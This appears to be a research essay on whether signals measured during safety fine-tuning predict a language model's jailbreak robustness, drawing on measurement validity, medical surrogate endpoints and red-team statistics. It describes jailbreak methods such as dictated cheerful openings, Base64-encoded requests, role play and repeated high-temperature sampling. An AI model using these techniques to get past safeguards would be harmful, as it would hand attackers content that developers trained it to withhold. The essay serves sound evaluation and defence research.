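# Do Training-Time Measurements Predict Jailbreak Robustness?

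## Safety fine-tuning, jailbreaks and the signals a training run produces

Safety fine-tuning is the further training of a language model so that it refuses or safely handles harmful requests. Developers apply it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and usually combine it with training to answer questions and follow instructions. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreak robustness is how well the model keeps refusing when an attacker with a specified level of access and effort tries to jailbreak it. Developers measure robustness by red teaming, in which people or programs attack the model, but thorough red teaming is slow and expensive. A training run produces many measurements that are easier to obtain, such as losses, refusal rates and distances from the original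 model. Whether any of them predicts robustness depends first on what safety fine-tuning changes in a model.

### Next-token probabilities and how fine-tuning changes them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose that after a harmful request a model gives "I" a probability of 0.90, and after "I" gives "cannot" a probability of 0.95. The probability that its response opens with "I cannot" is then 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

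The standard training loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each actual next token, summed over the text (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A token with probability 0.90 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Pretraining lowers this loss on ordinary text, so a freshly pretrained model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert had Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, complete a sentence about the US president in 2006, it named George W. Bush and then continued with unrelated facts typical of web pages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following instructions helpfully and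 safely. Below, the base model is the model before safety fine-tuning, and the aligned model is the same model after it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but on different text. Developers collect prompts with good answers, including refusals of harmful requests, and train the model to assign a higher probability to each token in those answers. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, and used about 13,000 prompts for SFT.

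Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores whole responses. In the InstructGPT recipe, labellers ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the rankings served to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single number. The language model then wrote answers of its own, and an algorithm adjusted it to make high-scoring answers more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual goal as

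average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference model)

where the reference model is normally the model as it stood after SFT, KL is a measure of distance between probability distributions, and β sets how heavily distance counts. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the answers.

Rafailov and colleagues' own method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), pursues the same goal without a separate reward model and without sampling new answers during training. It needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. For safety, the chosen answer might be a refusal and the rejected one a harmful reply. With p for the model's probability of an answer and q for the reference model's, the loss on a pair is

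−ln σ( β ln[p(chosen)/q(chosen)] − β ln[p(rejected)/q(rejected)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If training starts from the reference model, both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is ln 2, about 0.69. It falls as the model raises the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the model still orders wrongly pull hardest on its parameters.

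Developers use these methods in sequence. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, followed a current open recipe that includes safety examples in SFT and then applies DPO on general preference data. The full recipe ends with two stages of reinforcement learning that add no safety data. The model can therefore keep changing from one checkpoint (a copy saved during training) to the next long after the last safety example.

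### Refusal, jailbreak and attack success rate

A refusal is a response that declines the request. Refusals tend to be formulaic. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) sent 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

A jailbreak usually keeps the intent of a harmful request but changes its surface form, which moves the model away from refusing. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes this as a failure of invariance. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests attacked, that a judge counts as successful, though researchers disagree about what a judge should count. Qi and colleagues use the term only for tests with an attack, and call the share of harmful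 responses to plain requests the harmfulness rate. The distinction matters because a team can measure the harmfulness rate of any checkpoint in minutes, but wants to know the ASR.

### Why safety training fails

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) offered two explanations for why jailbreaks succeed. The models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, are long out of date, but *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attacks by these explanations.

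Wei and colleagues called one explanation competing objectives. Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that puts these aims in conflict. For example, the prompt may dictate a cheerful opening for the response. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless, and in ordinary text a refusal is very unlikely to follow a cheerful opening. Wei and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the dictated opening with a bare greeting, and GPT-4's harmful responses fell from 22% to 6% of 32 requests. The difference is only about five requests, so the test supports the explanation but doesn't establish the size of the effect. They also argued that the conflict is built into RLHF, because it penalizes a model for moving away from an earlier model, which trades safety against the earlier model's existing behavior.

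Wei and colleagues' other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms for which its training included no refusals. Their clearest example was Base64, a standard way of encoding data as a string of characters. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests in this form, while GPT-4 could read them and complied with about a third. Because the more capable model was more vulnerable, they doubted that scale alone would help. They could confirm this explanation only indirectly, since neither company had published its safety training data.

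Mismatched generalisation casts doubt on any signal that developers measure on prompts resembling the training data, because safety training has its full effect on those prompts and attackers can choose others. For their second test set, Wei and colleagues kept only the 317 requests that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused when asked plainly, so the refusal rate on plain requests was 100% by construction. When they tried three jailbreaks on each request, at least one worked on 96% of the requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude v1.3. Claude v1.3 also withstood every role-play attack in their collection, apparently because Anthropic had trained against role play, so its refusal rate on role-play prompts would have been excellent. Yet at least one other attack worked on each of the 32 requests in the smaller set.

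Scores on the two kinds of test are also loosely related in newer models. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) scored 121 models on plain safety and, separately, on resistance to jailbreaks, with 100 as the best score on each.

| Model | Plain safety | Jailbreak robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 99.0 | 56.8 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5 | 51.4 |
| Claude-4.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.6 | 99.5 |

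Among these four, the model with the lowest plain-safety score resisted jailbreaks best. A model's best and worst categories differed by an average of 47.0 points in the jailbreak tests, compared with 16.8 points in the plain-safety tests. Deniz and colleagues liken this to overfitting, in which a model does well on what it has seen and poorly elsewhere. The comparison is plausible, but they did not examine the training data that would settle it. They also tested finished products from different developers and left the providers' content filters on, so the scores do not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Two checkpoints from a single run have much more in common than Phi-4 and Qwen3.5 do, so a signal that fails to rank models from different companies might still rank those checkpoints correctly.

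### KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the distance in the RLHF penalty, is also among the most common training signals. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

where the sum runs over every outcome x. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Take one harmful request and sort all possible responses into refusals and everything else. The base model refuses with probability 0.20 and the aligned model with probability 0.98. Then

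KL(aligned to base) = 0.98 ln(0.98/0.20) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.80) ≈ 1.56 − 0.07 ≈ 1.48 nats

The order of the two models matters because the formula weights each outcome by its probability under the first distribution. Swapping the models gives about 2.63 nats.

The example also shows that the divergence can barely change when refusals become much more reliable. Suppose more training raised the aligned model's refusal probability from 0.98 to 0.999. Responses other than refusals would become twenty times rarer, falling from one in 50 to one in 1,000, and an attacker who can ask repeatedly would notice. Yet the divergence would rise only from 1.48 to 1.60 nats, and even a model that always refused could not exceed 1.61. Real calculations compare distributions over tokens or entire responses, so the divergence also reflects changes in tone, wording and length. A large value shows that the model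 has moved far from the base model, but not that the change is related to safety. It also matters where in the response the divergence occurs, and Qi and colleagues found it concentrated in the first few tokens.

### The families of signals

KL divergence belongs to one of four families of signals that a team can collect from a training run. The families differ in what they measure and what they require from the team.

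| Family | What it measures | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Output divergence | How far the model's token probabilities lie from those of a reference model | One pass of both models over a set of texts |
| Losses and likelihoods | How probable the model makes particular texts, such as the training answers or a standard refusal | Almost nothing for the training loss; one pass over the texts for anything else |
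| Refusal rates and cheap attacks | What the model does when it receives harmful requests, either plain or with a quick attack | Roughly 1 to 5 seconds of GPU time per request, and a judge to score the responses |
| Internal representations | Patterns in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output | One pass with access to the activations, and often labelled prompts to locate the pattern |

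*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for open models, mostly of under 10 billion parameters, on Nvidia H100 processors. Sending a plain request, or supplying the first words of the response, took about one second. An attack that directly adjusts the model's numerical input took about five seconds, and the full suite of six attacks took 1,731 seconds.

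Only refusal rates and low-compute attacks directly measure how the model responds to harmful requests. The other families of measurement are less direct, and each needs a further argument for why it should track robustness. Even a direct measurement may not predict robustness, since GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused 317 requests in plain form but were still vulnerable to jailbreaks using those requests.

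### Twenty checkpoints, two red-team evaluations

A team with twenty checkpoints may be able to red-team only two and must choose which. Beyer and colleagues name this kind of choice as a use for measurements that need few resources. If the team picks two at random, it has a one in ten chance of including the most robust checkpoint, so a signal is useful only if it improves on that chance.

The difficulty of the task depends on where the checkpoints come from. Chang and colleagues trained 150 one-billion-parameter models and tested them on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Two models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of their fine-tuning examples were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the models came from different pretraining runs on the same data. If all twenty checkpoints descend from one base model,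 much of what the red team learns about which prompts work on two of them may well apply to the other eighteen.

How often a model breaks depends less on the model it was fine-tuned from. Across Chang and colleagues' models, the random order of the fine-tuning examples accounted for 19% of the variation in that rate (uncertainty interval 11% to 37%). Those models had all completed the same fine-tuning, whereas checkpoints saved early and late in a run have seen different amounts of it and could differ by more. The team needs to rank its checkpoints by how often each will break under attack, and it has to decide which signal, if any, it can trust to pick the two checkpoints.

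## What makes a proxy measure valid

A proxy is a training signal that a team uses in place of a measurement of jailbreak robustness, and its validity determines whether the team should trust it. Social scientists have studied validity for decades because they measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as prejudice or intelligence. Medical statisticians have studied the closely related problem of when a quick laboratory result can stand in for survival. Work from both fields is useful for safety fine-tuning, although it was written about other subjects.

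### The concept, the red-team result and the proxy

Jailbreak robustness is a concept that can't be measured directly. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe three steps from a concept to a number. Systematisation turns a loose idea, such as safety, into a precise definition. Operationalisation turns the definition into a procedure with particular prompts, attacks and a judge. Execution runs the procedure to produce the number.

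For jailbreaks, the precise definition is a threat model with three parts: a rule for which responses count as a success for the attacker, a distribution of the harmful requests attackers would make, and the conditions attackers work under. Together these define the probability that an attack succeeds. The attack success rate (ASR) from a red-team evaluation estimates that probability, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates the survival rate among all such patients.

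A proxy measure can fail because of its definition or its measurement procedure. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a definition under which a response is unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". A team could measure this with perfect accuracy and learn nothing about safety. Even when the definition is sensible, the judge may apply it poorly. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found that two automated judges scoring identical outputs disagreed about which of two models was more vulnerable.

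A proxy is one step further from the concept than the measurement it predicts. If a team uses the refusal rate on plain requests to predict the attack success rate (ASR), and the ASR to estimate robustness, either the prediction or the estimate may be wrong. Below, the red-team result is the criterion, the measurement that a proxy should predict. Even a proxy that predicts the criterion perfectly measures robustness no better than the red-team evaluation does.

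### Content, convergent, discriminant and predictive validity

Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the concept its users say it measures. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, treats it as several properties, each with its own kind of evidence.

Content validity is the degree to which a test covers the relevant domain. A refusal rate on plain English requests has low content validity as a measure of jailbreak robustness, because it leaves out role play, encoded text and everything else an attacker might try. Red-team evaluations can have the same defect. One limited to role-play attacks would have missed the weaknesses that Wei and colleagues found in Claude v1.3.

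Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same concept. If one checkpoint refuses more often than another on one set of harmful requests, it should also do so on a second set. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this by running 53 finished models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that had saturated or had formatting problems, then compared how the rest ranked the models. Rankings on different refusal benchmarks were often nearly unrelated, and some ran in opposite directions. Refusal may consist of several distinct behaviours, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. Either way, a team can't assume that evidence for the refusal rate on one set of requests also holds for the rate on another.

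A measure has discriminant validity if it is not strongly related to measures of different concepts. A refusal rate most obviously needs to be distinguished from overcaution, since a model that refused every request would have a perfect refusal rate and be useless. Desai and colleagues found a strong trade-off between performance on refusal benchmarks and performance on over-refusal benchmarks, which consist of harmless requests that a cautious model may mistake for harmful ones. A refusal rate that rises during training may therefore reflect growing caution about all requests, and a team needs harmless requests in its test set to find out whether it does.

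Two measures can also agree because they share a method. Desai and colleagues estimated how well a shared concept and a shared scoring format each predicted the correlation between two benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they classified formats only by whether a language model was the judge, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. If a team uses the same judge to score its refusal rate and its red-team evaluation, some of the agreement between them may come from the judge.

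Predictive validity is the degree to which a measurement forecasts a later result. To test it, a team could record each checkpoint's KL divergence from the base model, red-team the checkpoints afterwards, and see whether their order by divergence matched their order of robustness. The team with twenty checkpoints needs this kind of validity most. A measurement must be reliable, meaning that it gives the same value when repeated, to have predictive validity, but reliability does not ensure it. KL divergence on a fixed set of texts will be almost identical every time, whether or not it predicts jailbreak robustness.

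### Surrogate endpoints and the surrogate paradox

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of the outcome researchers care about, usually because that outcome takes years to observe. A surrogate can predict the outcome well among patients and still mislead about a treatment's effect. The best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987 and tested whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack also prevent sudden death. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but an interim analysis in 1989 found higher mortality with two of them, flecainide and encainide, than with a placebo. The investigators stopped giving both, and a follow-up trial of a third drug ended in 1992 for the same reason.

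Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when, on average, a treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an invented example from earlier work by Chen and colleagues, in which the patients fall into two groups that the researchers cannot tell apart.

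| | 70% of patients | 30% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Good surrogate without the drug | 2% | 98% |
| Good surrogate with the drug | 99% | 79% |
| Good outcome if the surrogate is bad | 98% | 0% |
| Good outcome if the surrogate is good | 99% | 98% |

Over all patients, the drug raises the share with a good surrogate from 30.8% to 93.0%. Changing everyone's surrogate from bad to good would raise the share with a good outcome by 30.1 percentage points. Yet the drug lowers the share with a good outcome from 97.4% to 92.5%. In the larger group, 70% of patients, the drug raises the share with a good surrogate by 97 points, but changing the surrogate from bad to good improves outcomes by only 1 point. The gain across all patients is therefore 0.70 × 0.97 × 0.01, or about 0.7 points. In the other 30%, the same change in the surrogate improves outcomes by 98 points, but the drug lowers the share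 with a good surrogate by 19 points. The resulting loss is 0.30 × 0.19 × 0.98, or about 5.6 points.

The same thing could happen in safety fine-tuning. Here the units are harmful requests, the treatment is a new training recipe, the surrogate is refusal of the plain request, and the outcome is a failed jailbreak. Suppose the model lacks the knowledge to answer 70% of the requests harmfully, so attacks on them nearly always fail whether or not it refuses. For the other 30%, refusal is the only protection. With the figures above, the new recipe would raise the refusal rate on plain requests from 31% to 93% but also raise the ASR from 2.6% to 7.5%. These figures are extreme, but a milder version could occur whenever a recipe adds refusals on requests the model can't answer harmfully and weakens them on requests it can.

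In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a valid surrogate, which is that the outcome be independent of the treatment given the surrogate:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

In training terms, the condition is that once a team knows whether the model refused a plain request, knowing which recipe produced the model should not change its estimate of whether a jailbreak of that request will succeed. If the condition holds and both refusal and jailbreak success are recorded as yes or no, the recipe's effect on the jailbreak success rate equals its effect on the refusal rate multiplied by the difference in jailbreak success rate between requests the model refused and requests it did not.

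The drug example violates the condition badly. Among patients with a bad surrogate, about 97% of those not on the drug have a good outcome, compared with about 10% of those on it, because nearly everyone whose surrogate is still bad on the drug belongs to the vulnerable group. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives looser conditions that also rule out the paradox: a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, the treatment shifts the surrogate upwards, and treated units do at least as well as untreated ones at every level of the surrogate. The example fails the last of these. Checking either version directly requires outcome data under the new treatment, which the surrogate was meant to make unnecessary.

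Yin and colleagues offer a test that needs outcome data only under the old treatment. They assume that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate and that researchers already know how strongly the surrogate affects the outcome. Under these assumptions, the paradox is impossible if the surrogate's effect exceeds a threshold calculated from the data. In the example, the threshold is about 37 percentage points and the surrogate's effect is 30.1, so the test correctly warns that the paradox is possible. A safety team could in principle apply the same test after red-teaming only its old model. However, it would seldom know the effect of refusal on robustness that precisely, or be sure that a training recipe affects robustness only through refusal.

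Prentice's condition also guarantees nothing about individual cases. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the condition holds exactly and the treatment improves the outcome by 3 percentage points on average, yet 23.5% of individuals do worse with the treatment than without it. For a model, the ASR would fall slightly while almost a quarter of the requests went from safe to exploitable, and a team that compared only average rates would not see these new failures.

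*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions from the statistician Tyler VanderWeele that offer a less formal check. For a training recipe, the first is whether the recipe could harm robustness by a route that bypasses the signal, for instance by making the model better at reading encoded text. The second is whether the signal and robustness could be correlated only because both depend on something else, such as the choice of base model. The third is whether the recipe could change the signal on different requests from those where the signal matters. If the answer to all three is "probably not", a team has some reason for confidence, though the answers are matters of judgement.

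### The unit of validation

The unit of validation is whatever researchers compare when they test a proxy, which may be prompts, checkpoints, models or training interventions. Evidence from one unit does not automatically apply to another, so a signal that identifies vulnerable requests may still fail to identify the better training recipe.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer. Some patients who receive drugs before surgery have no cancer remaining in the tissue samples taken at surgery. At any given time afterwards, their rate of relapse and other serious events is 0.44 times that of patients with remaining cancer. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on this response explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on later events (95% confidence interval 0% to 25%), so treatments that produced this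 response in more patients did not predictably produce better long-term results. The corresponding figure was 85% for another proxy, survival without a recurrence after treatment for one type of early breast cancer.

Buyse and colleagues explain the gap partly by confounding, since patients with milder disease tend to have both a good surrogate and a good outcome whatever the treatment does. Another reason is that doctors may give stronger therapy to patients whose surrogate shows no response. Similarly, if developers see a low refusal rate halfway through training and add safety data, the low reading will precede a robust model. A surrogate can also become less valid over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, one surrogate explained 98% of the variation in treatment effects on survival when few later treatments existed, but 46% in a more recent analysis.

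*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, writes about product teams that score each change to an AI feature with an automated evaluation. These teams want to know when the score is good enough to release the change without an A/B test, a randomised experiment on users. The paper does not discuss jailbreaks, so the last column of this table is an analogy.

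| Level | Unit | Question for a product team | Counterpart in safety fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | One model output | Does the judge agree with people? | Does the score for a response match a human label of that response? |
| Cross-system | One model | Does the benchmark rank models as people do? | Does the signal rank different developers' models by ASR? |
| Unit | One user within an A/B test | Does the change affect the outcome only through the surrogate? | Given the signal for a request, does the recipe still affect whether an attack on it succeeds? |
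| Trial | One change to the product | Do changes in the score predict changes in the outcome? | When one change to the training recipe moves the signal, does the ASR move as predicted? |

Product teams usually collect output-level and cross-system evidence, but the decision to release a change depends on trial-level evidence. The comparison of 121 finished models by Deniz and colleagues is also cross-system evidence, and the team with twenty checkpoints needs evidence closer to the trial level. Each step between checkpoints is a change in training, although successive steps in one run are not independent experiments.

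Schultzberg proves that validity at the unit level and validity at the trial level are logically independent, with a counterexample in each direction. In one, every change raises the surrogate by either 1 or 2 units and affects the outcome only through the surrogate, so Prentice's condition always holds. But the strength and sign of the link between surrogate and outcome vary from change to change, so that the effect on the outcome is +1 or −1 with equal probability, however much the surrogate rose. The surrogate is therefore valid within each experiment, but its rise in a new experiment doesn't help predict the effect on the outcome. A training signal might behave like this if one recipe raised the KL divergence by making refusals firmer and another raised it by the same amount by making answers chattier and more compliant.

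In the opposite construction, each change has the same average effect on the surrogate and on the outcome, so the surrogate predicts the result perfectly at the trial level. But each user's surrogate and outcome contain unrelated noise, so the outcome still depends on the treatment once the surrogate is known, and Prentice's condition fails. A signal could therefore be poor at identifying which requests will jailbreak a model and still rank training recipes correctly.

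The proof is purely mathematical and applies to any data with this structure. The practical advice is harder to apply to jailbreaks, because attackers adapt to the model in front of them, whereas ordinary users do not search for a product's weak points. Schultzberg's worked example also assumes a record of 200 past changes with measured outcomes, and few safety teams are likely to have red-teamed 200 variants of a training recipe. Safety teams do have the advantage of being able to measure both the signal and the attack result on the same request. Product teams cannot pair their measurements this way, because they evaluate outputs but run A/B tests on users.

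### The probability that the true effect has the wrong sign

For a new change, the team sees the proxy move by some amount x and wants to know the chance that the change did no good. Schultzberg writes this as P(τ ≤ 0 | X = x), where X is the observed change in the proxy and τ is the true effect on the outcome. For safety fine-tuning, τ would be the true reduction in ASR. If the effects of past changes follow a bivariate normal distribution and the new change comes from the same population, then

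P(τ ≤ 0 | X = x) = Φ(−m/√v)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m is the predicted effect on the outcome given x, and v is the variance that remains around the prediction. Noise in the proxy pulls m towards the average effect of past changes and increases v, so a noisier proxy tells the team less.

Schultzberg's worked example is a customer support agent. The average change raises the evaluation score by 0.5 percentage points and the share of problems solved by 0.05 points, the standard error of the score is 1 point, and the true effects on the two have a squared correlation of 0.6. His formula then gives these probabilities:

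| Observed change in the score | Chance that the true effect is zero or harmful |
|---|---|
| Not measured | 43% |
| +1 point | 33% |
| +2 points | 19% |
| +2.94 points | 10% |

A team that accepts a 10% risk would release a change above +2.94 points, reject one below −3.02, and run an A/B test on anything in between. It would still have to test about 80% of changes, even though the proxy is fairly good. By analogy, a signal of this quality would rarely justify skipping a red-team evaluation. It could still help the team choose which two of twenty checkpoints to evaluate, because a mistake there means missing a better candidate, and the red team still examines the two chosen.

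Schultzberg says the paper's strongest assumption is that the new change comes from the same population as the old ones. A team that starts to optimise the signal may violate this assumption, a danger described by Goodhart's law.

The calculation also assumes that errors in the proxy average out, which fails when the judge's accuracy differs between the old and new versions. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the judge recognises 90% of good outputs from the old version and 87% of those from the new one. A true improvement of 2 points then appears as a decline of 0.25 points, and adding test items makes this estimate more precise without correcting it. Safety fine-tuning is prone to this error because it changes how refusals are worded, so a judge that detects the old wording may miss some of the new refusals.

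### Weak correlations and misleading strong ones

Suppose a team has several past recipe changes, with an observed effect on the signal and on the ASR for each. The correlation between the two columns will usually understate the true relationship, because both contain sampling noise. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that reflects real differences:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

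If the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, then in a large sample

observed squared correlation = reliability of proxy × reliability of outcome × true squared correlation

In Schultzberg's example, the variance of the true effects on the score is 4 and the noise variance is 1, so the reliability of the proxy is 4/5, or 0.8. For the outcome, the true variance and the noise variance are both 0.09, which gives 0.5. With a true squared correlation of 0.6, the team would observe

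0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

The true effect on the proxy accounts for 60% of the variation in the true effect on the outcome, but measurement noise makes it appear to account for only 24%. A reliability of 0.5 is quite possible for a red-team result. If the true attack success rates of a group of checkpoints have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points around 30%, and the red team tries 250 independent requests on each, the standard error is about 2.9 points and the reliability is about 0.52. Researchers often ignore this noise. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 445 articles on benchmarks found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

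A team that knows its standard errors can reverse the calculation to recover 0.6, since 0.24 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6. But the correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are uncorrelated. When Schultzberg simulated errors with a correlation of 0.3, his corrected estimate averaged 0.86 instead of the true 0.60, and with a correlation of 0.5 it reached 0.98. A team that computes its refusal rate and ASR from the same sample of requests risks a similar overestimate.

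A weak correlation can also mean that the proxy is irrelevant to the outcome. Schultzberg also analysed 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy, comparing a language model's ratings of how informative each headline was with how often readers clicked. The reliabilities were high, at 0.93 and 0.74, but the squared correlation was only 0.023 after correction. This is unsurprising because informativeness and clicks are different things, but it illustrates how a team can tell a noisy proxy from an irrelevant one.

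A strong correlation can mislead when it comes from a mixture of groups. Schultzberg constructs another example with two classes of change, one with a high average effect on both the proxy and the outcome, and the other with a low average effect on both. The squared correlation between the two effects is zero within each class and 0.81 when he pools them. Checkpoints could easily produce this pattern. If a team combines ten that have had almost no safety training with ten that have completed it, nearly any signal related to safety will correlate with the ASR, because both differ between the two groups. That correlation would not help the team choose among the ten finished checkpoints. Schultzberg describes validation across different companies' models as the extreme case of the same mistake.

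### Criterion contamination

The labels researchers use to check a proxy can also create false confidence. Criterion contamination occurs when the labels depend on the same surface feature as the proxy and sometimes disagree with the behaviour that matters. For example, a proxy might measure the probability that a model's response opens with "I cannot", while a judge counts any response containing that phrase as a refusal. The two will agree almost perfectly, even on responses that open with the phrase and then give the harmful answer.

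Xiao (2026) proves in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* that a score can have an AUC of 1 against the proxy labels and any AUC from 0 to 1 against the target behaviour. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. Even perfect agreement with the proxy labels therefore doesn't guarantee that a score predicts the target behaviour better than chance.

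The construction is short. Draw each case's score evenly between 0 and 1, and make the proxy label positive whenever the score is above 0.5, so that the score separates the proxy labels perfectly. Now let the target label match the proxy label in a random share a of cases and be its opposite in the rest. A case with a positive target label has a score in the upper half with probability a, and a case with a negative one has a score in the lower half with the same probability. When both are true, which happens with probability a², the score certainly ranks the pair correctly. When both scores fall in the same half, which happens with probability 2a(1 − a), it does so half the time. The AUC for the target is therefore

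a² + a(1 − a) = a

If the two kinds of label agree in 90% of cases, the AUC is 0.9. If they agree in half, the score is no better than chance, and if they never agree, it ranks every pair in the wrong order. The score and the proxy labels are the same in all three situations, so testing the score against the proxy labels cannot distinguish them.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not imply that contaminated labels usually mislead. Xiao also shows that accuracy does transfer if the distributions of scores among positive cases and among negative cases change only slightly when the target labels replace the proxy labels. The AUC can change by at most the sum of the two differences, so with differences of 0.05 each, a perfect AUC could fall no lower than 0.90. To measure these differences, a team needs both kinds of label on the same responses, which it can get by, for example, having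 people label a sample of the responses the automated judge has scored.

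## How red teaming measures jailbreak robustness

A red-team result depends on the model and on six choices the testers make: the harmful requests, the attacks, the number of attempts, the sampling method, the judge, and the rule for combining the judge's verdicts into one number. Two teams that choose differently can rank the same two checkpoints in opposite orders, and a training-time measurement that predicts one team's ranking will then fail to predict the other's.

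### The parts of an attack success rate

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common form of the ASR, which amounts to

ASR(K) = (1/n) Σᵢ max[ J(qᵢ, yᵢ₁), …, J(qᵢ, yᵢK) ]

where n is the number of harmful requests, K is the number of attempts on each, qᵢ is a request, yᵢₜ is the model's response to attempt t, and J is the judge's verdict, either 1 or 0. The attack determines which prompt the model receives at each attempt, and the sampling settings affect which response comes back. Taking the maximum means that a single success is enough to count the request as broken. Some researchers average over the attempts instead, which gives the share of responses that succeed.

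The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01, this is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten and about 63% for 100. The calculation assumes that every request is equally easy to break. Two invented checkpoints illustrate what happens when that is not so:

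| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 20% on one request in ten, zero on the rest | 1% on every request |
| ASR with one attempt | 2% | 1% |
| ASR with 100 attempts | 10% | 63% |

Checkpoint B is more robust against someone who tries once, and much less robust against someone who keeps trying.

Chouldechova and colleagues observed a similar effect in Llama 2 chat models. They sent 100 harmful requests under 49 sampling settings and drew 49 responses to each request under each setting. The settings included temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. The single-attempt ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but they raised the success rate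 of others from practically zero to slightly above it, and 49 attempts were enough for those to succeed at least once.

Repeated sampling can produce harmful responses from a model that appears to refuse everything. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without any jailbreak. With one response per request, there were no successes under any of their three judges. When they drew 100 responses to each request at an ordinary temperature, half of the requests had at least one success under the judge that scores how useful a response is. One author, reading the responses informally, estimated the share at about 42%.

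### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates can be compared only if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate estimates its probability accurately (measurement validity).

Chouldechova and colleagues give a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues as an example of an incoherent comparison. The study reported an ASR of 89% for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older attack called GCG. However, it counted its own attack as successful if the best of 392 responses succeeded, while GCG had one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. In a separate test, they sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests produced at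 least one success. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same requests with about 50 attempts. The comparison is rough because the judges differed, but much of that method's apparent effectiveness may have come from repeated attempts.

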